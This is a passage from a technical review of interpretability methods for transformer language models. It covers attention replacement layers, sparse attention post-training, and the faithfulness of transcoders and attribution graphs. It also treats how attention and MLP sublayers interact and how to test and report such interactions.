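Another option is to replace attention with simpler units, as transcoders do for MLPs. *Progress on Attention*, an informal Anthropic report by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes one attempt, a layer with many extra heads trained to imitate a real attention layer while keeping each head simple. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the team couldn't solve the training problems.

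Their multi-token transcoders worked better. These are trained on the output of a whole layer and can represent attention and the MLP together, because a feature can either move between tokens or stay where it is. Many of the 100,000 features stayed at their own token and so acted like MLP features. When the researchers restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The model therefore seems to spread some attention functions over several heads, so listing individual heads may be the wrong way to describe them. But multi-token transcoders take their attention patterns from the original heads, so they can't be used to explain those patterns.

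OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, applied the idea of a wide replacement layer to attention and called the result low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. It has many small heads, each of which copies information along a single direction, and only a few are active at a time. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combines Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer transformer, so that sparse parts replace both sublayers. The resulting graph showed a clear induction circuit, but the model was too limited for the researchers to find more interesting behaviour.

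The team has since built "complete replacement models" for Qwen3-1.7B. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, can generate graphs from them. In these graphs, transcoder features and Lorsa heads are separate nodes. The site also lists the query and key features that contribute most to each Lorsa head's attention score, so readers can see both what the head copies and why it attends where it does. However, the nodes are parts of the replacement model, and a single node may represent something that several heads in the original model do together.

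### Making the model's own attention sparser

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model instead of the tracing tool. They multiplied the softmax weight for each pair of query position $i$ and key position $j$ by a gate that is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed). The gate opens with probability $\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. They then trained the model further to open as few gates as possible, while constraining its prediction loss to stay close to its original value.

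In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the possible connections between tokens stayed active, while the loss rose from 3.48 to a target of 3.50. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% stayed active, with a loss target of 2.29 compared with an original loss of 2.25. The average GPT-2 head kept far fewer than one connection per token. Because all the gates at a position can close at once, a head no longer has to attend to a sink in order to write nothing.

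Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. To measure how much an edge depends on one head, they recomputed the edge with that head's contribution removed. In the sparse model, 90% of the influence on an average edge came from 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original. Computing these attributions took several minutes per graph, down from several hours.

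For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the effect of "large" features on the prediction "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. Features for bracketed text mostly determined these heads' queries, and features for both "opposite" and "large" determined their keys. Draye and colleagues see this as agreeing with Kamath and colleagues' analysis of the French version of the prompt in Haiku. The two results agree only partly, because the "opposite" features in Haiku acted through the query.

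These graphs describe the sparse model, which may solve a task differently from the original. Draye and colleagues trained all of GPT-2's weights, so training could have moved some computation from attention to the MLPs. Similar loss and benchmark scores don't rule this out. The method is therefore most useful when the sparse model can be used in place of the original.

OpenAI trained a weight-sparse transformer, in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to few parts of the residual stream. The model handles only Python code. Lin and colleagues released a viewer for its MLPs but not for its attention, and warned that the work had not been fully validated. A neuron can still have two meanings despite the sparse weights. One responds to the keyword "for" when its activation is positive and to the function "sorted" when it is negative.

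### Splitting one layer with integrated gradients

*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) uses layer-wise integrated gradients, which need no extra training. Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the real input, and the resulting contributions sum to the total change in the output. In the toy layer, if we raise both heads' outputs together from zero, the neuron stays off for the first half of the path and then rises to 1. Each head gets credit for half of that activation, whereas ablating the heads one at a time would credit each with the whole effect.

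Suzuki and colleagues apply this separately to the attention sublayer and to the step from attention's output to the end of the layer. If a head takes 80% of its output from token $i$ and supplies 60% of the change in the layer's output, the route from $i$ through that head accounts for 48% of that change. They sum these products over all heads and compare the total with integrated gradients for the whole layer.

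In tests on BERT-base, an older model in which tokens can attend in both directions, the agreement depended mainly on the baseline for attention and was best when that baseline was the target token's own embedding. The method reduces each change in a vector to its length, so it can show how much a token contributed through each sublayer but not what information it contributed.

### Do the graphs describe the model's own computation?

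The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a graph can match a model exactly on one prompt and still describe it badly, because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoders miss. The best cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base in *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), with 32,768 features per layer, left 27% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained. A version that activated equally many features in every layer left more than 40% unexplained in layers 15 to 19. The study also excluded tokens with extremely large activations, almost all of which were first tokens, so the transcoder probably doesn't describe the spikes that support many attention sinks.

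A transcoder with little error can still misrepresent how the model reaches its output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) shows this with a small hand-built model that computes "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is. The first layer's neurons compute the two XORs, and one neuron in the second layer combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features mapped the four inputs directly to the final answer, like a lookup table. A graph built from this transcoder would therefore show one step where the model takes two. Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, found both steps.

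The training objective encourages this shortcut. It penalises each active feature, but the penalty increases only a little when a feature that is already active writes to more layers. One common penalty uses the length of the vector formed by joining all the feature's output vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has length 3, whereas the lengths for nine separate features, each writing to one layer, add up to 9.

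In GPT-2 Small, Lange and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while their per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, features in the first two layers supplied nearly all the contributions to the top prediction in the cross-layer graphs. By contrast, Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder used the most features in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B and very few in the last ones, so the strength of the bias toward early layers may depend on the model or the training method.

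The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software licence. In the per-layer graph, a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs helped predict "sell". This feature was active on 11 of 20 other texts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing it made the model predict "selling". The cross-layer graph had no such feature and looked like pure memorisation. Lange and colleagues can't be certain which graph is right, since nobody knows the true circuit, but the general feature probably matters because suppressing it changed the prediction.

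They studied only MLPs. Attention should limit the problem, because a feature in an early layer can use only information that has already reached its token. It can't replace a later step that depends on information an attention head hasn't yet moved there. The shortcut is therefore most likely where several MLPs in a row work on information already at the token.

A separate doubt concerns the features themselves. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features have nearly the same input and output weights as a single MLP neuron. Across 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, these "neuron features" made up about 50% of the active features in late layers, and more in the Gemma models.

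They then compared each transcoder's Jacobian with that of the MLP. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was only about 0.3. The neuron features alone reached the same figure, and the remaining features reached about 0.05. When they trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, most features that appeared in both were neuron features. These results suggest that many of the other features reflect the transcoder's training more than the model. However, the Jacobian covers only small changes, so these features could still predict the effects of larger changes.

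Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked briefly at two cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. This fits Lange and colleagues' argument, but it would also happen if several layers jointly computed one feature, which is the case cross-layer transcoders are meant to capture.

Arora and colleagues' sparse neuron circuits also suggest that neurons are good enough as nodes. If so, a graph could combine them with the model's own heads. A neuron's output weights are fixed, so researchers could expand attention scores into contributions from pairs of neurons without training a dictionary. Neuron labels would be less reliable than transcoder feature labels, though. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but clearly harder across their whole range of activations.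 Neurons also missed narrow concepts. Transcoder features fired on the right two-word phrase for 76% of the phrases tested, while neurons almost never did.

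## What does each pattern of coupling mean for an interpretation?

An attention sublayer and an MLP can reinforce or cancel each other, a head can activate a neuron, an MLP can control where a later head attends, one component can compensate when another is removed, or the sublayers can be unrelated. Each pattern calls for a different interpretation. Statistics alone often can't distinguish them, so the table gives an intervention to test for each.

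| Pattern | What the statistics show | Intervention that separates it from its rivals | Mistake from studying one sublayer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Positive cosine between the outputs | Replace the earlier output only in the later sublayer's input; the later output changes only if it depends on the earlier one | Crediting one sublayer with a decision that both support |
| Cancellation | Negative cosine, even after subtracting the means | Scale the earlier output in the later sublayer's input; the opposition should grow with it | Counting an output that never reaches the prediction |
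| Chain from head to neuron | The neuron's activation rises with the head's contribution to its input; the cosine between their outputs may be zero | Path patching from the head to the neuron | Treating the neuron as the source of information that the head brought |
| MLP control of attention | The head's attention weights change with the neuron's activation | Remove the neuron's output only from the head's query or key | Explaining what the head copies but not why it attends there |
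| Backup | Little or nothing in normal runs | Ablate each alone, then both, with normalisation fixed; the backup alone costs nothing, but the joint loss exceeds the sum | Dismissing an important component because its loss costs little |
| No dependence | Nothing beyond a null model that matches token and position | Path patching on varied prompts has no effect, and joint ablation costs the sum of the separate losses | None for this pair of components |

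Suppose a late head and a late MLP both raise the logit of "Paris". If the MLP responds to the head's output, then changing the head also changes the MLP's contribution, and an explanation needs both steps. If both respond to something earlier, their contributions are more separate. Separate contributions are probably common late in a model. Csordás and colleagues converted the residual stream into a next-token prediction at each depth and compared it with the final one. They concluded that later layers mostly refine the current prediction. Layers that do this can raise the same token's logit without depending on one another.

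A negative cosine is just as ambiguous, because a third component further upstream could cause both contributions. Rushing and Nanda therefore use the term "erasure" only when the later component responds to the earlier one. In their example of erasure, ablating a component with a direct effect of 1 has a total effect of only 0.3. If a third component caused both contributions, the total effect would be the full 1.

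*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) gives an example of the chain from a 12-layer model with GPT-2's architecture. Oskin found 18 components that could produce the prediction "have" with every other head channel and neuron at that position set to zero. (A channel is one of the 64 numbers that a head copies.) In the intact model, only one of the 18 changed the prediction when removed, a channel of a layer 1 head. It feeds a neuron in layer 10, which feeds a layer 11 neuron that promotes "have" above every other token. "Have" isn't among the 999 tokens that the layer 1 channel promotes most, so the channel's direct output gives no hint of its role. The channel supplies only 2% of the layer 10 neuron's input, but it feeds several other members of the set, so patching one route from it might show little effect.

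An MLP that controls attention can have almost no direct effect on the logits, as with the MLP that creates Llama 2's attention sink, so measuring only direct effects can miss its role. Studying only the heads can miss what controls their attention. For example, the "Aunt Sally" graph, which kept attention frozen, did not show why the heads attended to the name.

No dependence is the hardest pattern to establish, because path patching can miss real links. A claim of no dependence is more convincing if the same test detects a known link on the same prompts.

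### When direct logit attribution misleads

Direct logit attribution assumes that a component's output stays in the residual stream until the end. If an early head adds 2 to a logit and later heads remove 1.8 of it, the method attributes a large positive contribution to the early head and large negative contributions to several later ones, although their net contribution is only 0.2.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this problem in GELU-4L, a four-layer model. They tracked a head's output $b$ through the residual stream $a$ with the projection ratio

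$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2},$$

which measures how much of $b$ is present in $a$. For one head in the first layer (layer 0), the ratio was about 1 after the head wrote its output and stayed close to 1 through layer 1. After the attention sublayer of layer 2, it fell to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote against the early head's output, and together they removed 90.7% of it in the median case.

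To test whether these heads were responding to the early head, Janiak and colleagues deleted its output from the vectors that the six heads copy. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the removal depends on the early head's output. Elhage and colleagues had suspected this kind of memory management, though here heads do the clearing rather than MLPs.

Janiak and colleagues then looked for prompts on which attribution would give the wrong answer. They picked four tokens whose unembedding directions line up with the early head's output, and wrote a prompt for each that makes it the natural next word. For example, the model continues "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom". The early head gets a high attribution score for favouring "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, its score barely changed. The same replacement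 greatly changed the scores of the other heads that attribution ranked highly.

The replacement test shows that the head doesn't use the prompt to choose "bottom", but it could still contribute by favouring the same word on every prompt. The evidence that later heads remove its output makes this unlikely. Janiak and colleagues chose the tokens to make the method fail, so the examples show that the error can happen, but not how often. Across ordinary text, the layer 2 heads removed an average of 61% of the contribution that attribution assigned to the early head.

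Oskin's results suggest that opposing contributions are widespread in newer models too. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution. At that ratio, a net contribution of 10 logits comes from about 80 in favour and 70 against. The number of components that seem to matter therefore depends heavily on whether a researcher lets opposing contributions cancel. In the 12-layer model, 53 components account for 90% of the net contribution, but almost 24,000 are needed to reach 90% of the total when signs are ignored.

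Counting the net contributions doesn't solve the problem. When Oskin removed the highest-ranked components, the token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions. He attributes the difference to self-repair, but the loss of later erasure and the change in normalisation could also contribute.

Attribution also favours late layers, whose outputs are closer to the form the unembedding takes as input. In Oskin's model, the later half of the layers got about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half, but removing the top 16 components changed the prediction about as often for the earlier half (29% of cases) as for the later half (32%). *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) also criticises the method for missing effects that pass through later components, and so explaining early layers poorly. Oskin acknowledges that his own ranking has this limitation.

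Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and adding activation patching. Another check that takes little compute is to track the projection ratio of a component's output through to the last layer before giving the component any direct credit. A low final ratio means the direct score needs a second test, but it doesn't prove erasure, because an unrelated component may write in the opposite direction.

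### Do features persist from one layer to the next?

Patrawala and colleagues argue that cancellation between neighbouring layers also affects what SAE features mean. Under their propose-and-reject hypothesis, the residual stream after any layer contains both lasting features and proposals that are about to be cancelled, and an SAE trained at that layer can't distinguish the two. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why many SAE features have vague labels, why steering needs strong amplification, and why transcoders work better than SAEs.

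Their experiments support selective cancellation but don't test propose-and-reject, and none of them used SAEs, steering or transcoders. The three explanations are therefore conjectures.

On vague labels, Patrawala and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which a language model judged more than half of the active SAE features irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text. Some of these features could be proposals that the next layer will remove. But the stream contains the outputs of all earlier layers, and only the most recent proposals would still be uncorrected, so it is unclear whether they could account for half of the active features. A simpler explanation is that researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, and the label may not fit the texts that activate it weakly. Comparing models would help, because GPT-2's neighbouring layers don't oppose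 each other on average. If correction causes the vague labels, SAEs trained on GPT-2 should have fewer of them than comparable SAEs trained on Llama.

Steering means adding a feature's direction to the stream, or increasing its activation, to change what the model writes. Patrawala and colleagues cite the same study as finding that effective steering can need up to ten times a feature's highest normal activation. Their explanation is that the added vector must exceed what the next layer can correct. If the next layer removes up to 2 units along a direction, a push of 1 disappears and a push of 10 leaves 8. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correction started to level off at large scales, which is consistent with this explanation. But that experiment scaled a whole layer's output, not a single feature, and the tenfold figure comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model they didn't test.

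There are several rival explanations:

- The tenfold figure may say little about the minimum needed. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the study in question, which Anthropic first published in 2024, aimed to show that features have the expected effects and did not rigorously compare its steering with other methods. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that people usually tune the strength ad hoc, since too little has no effect and too much degrades the output.
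- A feature may be small compared with the whole stream. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that the stream's length varies a lot between layers and models, and so sets the strength as a fraction of that length. If a feature's highest activation is 5 and the stream has length 100, normal strength adds only 5% and tenfold strength adds 50%.
- Much of the added vector may do nothing useful. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) changes only the coordinates that best separate wanted from unwanted behaviour, and reports better results with less intervention.
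- The direction may be wrong. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) studies vectors made by subtracting average activations on examples of unwanted behaviour from those on examples of wanted behaviour. On three of four tasks, the vector pushed the model the wrong way at most layers. This could explain weak steering, but not why amplification helps, because a stronger push in the wrong direction should make things worse.

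One could test the correction account by steering with vectors of equal length, some along directions that the next layer counteracts and others along directions that it doesn't. If both need the same strength, correction isn't the main cause. Patrawala and colleagues suggest using the layer's Jacobian to find directions that it doesn't correct, but leave this to future work.

They argue that because a transcoder takes a layer's input as its own, it can represent a correction as a response to that input. A cross-layer transcoder could also represent a proposal and its removal together. This is plausible, but a transcoder would have an advantage even without correction, because it also captures the MLP's nonlinear step. A single cross-layer feature also can't use the context that attention brings in later, which the rejecting layer is supposed to rely on. Comparing the advantage of transcoders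 in models with and without strong cancellation would help settle the question.

### Similar directions and actual links

Whether one feature feeds another depends on the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads. Researchers often match features across layers by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, which compares only the directions they write and so can miss these connections. In the toy layer, for example, the heads activated the neuron although they wrote at right angles to its output.

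Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested the matching method on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used separate SAEs for the residual stream before the layer, the MLP's output, and the stream after the layer. They then looked for triples in which a state feature $s$ (before the layer) and an update feature $u$ (from the MLP) together predict a target feature $t$ (after it). The score for each triple was

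$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[t\mid s,u]-\mathbb{E}[t\mid s]-\mathbb{E}[t\mid u]+\mathbb{E}[t]}{\mathrm{std}(t)}.$$

If the target averages 1 overall, 2 when either feature is active and 6 when both are, the numerator is 6 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 3. It would be zero if the two effects added, so the score is a statistical analogue of the interaction term. The score can be high even when neither feature causes the target, so Droste and colleagues removed the update feature from the MLP's output and measured the change in the target. They counted a change of at least two standard deviations as strong.

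Of 262,735 triples, 38,125 (14.5%) had a strong effect. In 88.0% of these strong triples, the target's decoder vector had a cosine below 0.7 with the decoder vectors of both the state and update features, and in 62.1%, both cosines were below 0.4. Among all triples with an update-target cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% had a strong effect. A high cosine is therefore decent evidence for a direct write, but a low cosine is only weak evidence that there is no link.

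A target can also depend on several small contributions. If the target direction is (½, ½, ½, ½) and four features each write along a different coordinate, each feature has a cosine of only 0.5 with the target, but together they supply all of it.

The result is weaker for Gemma 3 4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-scoring triples. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of the strong cases and below 0.4 in only 18.9%. Ranking triples by the update-target cosine alone recovered 68.2% of the strong cases. The difference may come from the model, the layer, the SAEs or the choice of triples.

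"Strong" may also overstate some of these effects. If a feature has activation 10 on one token in 10,000 and is otherwise zero, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.1, so a fall from 10 to 9.8 would count as strong. Some of the links that cosine similarity missed may therefore be real but minor. Reporting the share of the target's activation that disappears would show which ones are.

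Comparing directions in the wrong way can also hide a real link. Oskin first used the unembedding to describe what a component writes, and the next component's own layer's representation of tokens to describe what that component reads. The two descriptions had a correlation of −0.02. When he described both the second way, the correlation was 0.28, and the same links beat a random control in 76% of cases.

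In a preliminary note from May 2026, Anthropic researchers compared two features of a cross-layer transcoder that both seem to represent "green". The features respond to similar texts and promote similar tokens, and both are active when the model answers "What is the color of grass?" But only one of them, when inhibited, changes the answer from "Green" to "Red".

The researchers could distinguish the two features by the downstream features they feed. They ranked these by virtual weights, adjusted for how often the features are active together. The feature that mattered feeds others about naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", while the other feeds features about hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited this second feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. This is good evidence that the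 second feature has its own effect, on the answer to a different question.

They then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. Only one feature per group changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked that feature first, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Score |
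|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream connections helped more than the promoted tokens did, but the ranking was still often wrong, and ten groups are too few for a precise estimate. The connections are best used to choose which features to steer, since only steering demonstrates an effect.

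### How to report an interaction

A claim that two sublayers interact should specify the components, the unit used to count them, the model's block type and the prompts. When Oskin counted whole heads instead of their channels, the number of components accounting for 90% of a prediction fell from 53 to 24. If the evidence is a correlation or cosine similarity, the claim should include the null model and avoid causal verbs such as "activates" or "suppresses".

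Researchers who report an intervention should state what they replaced, with what, and along which route, and should distinguish direct effects from total ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) explains that an ordinary gradient between two components combines their direct link with every route through other components, and that even a direct link can skip many layers. A control of the same size, such as a random head from the same layer, shows how large an effect to expect from any disturbance.

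Measuring the gap between the answer's logit and the highest competing logit is also better than measuring the answer's logit alone, because a change in normalisation can shift all the logits together. In some of the models Oskin tested, the two measures gave opposite directions for the effect up to 45% of the time.

A hypothetical report might say: "On 500 new prompts, replacing head A's output only in neuron B's input lowered B's activation by 40%, compared with 2% for a random head from the same layer. The answer's logit lead fell by 0.3. We did not test indirect routes." This result would justify the claim that A helps activate B on prompts of that kind. It wouldn't show that A and B are the main cause of the answer, or that B has no other source of input.
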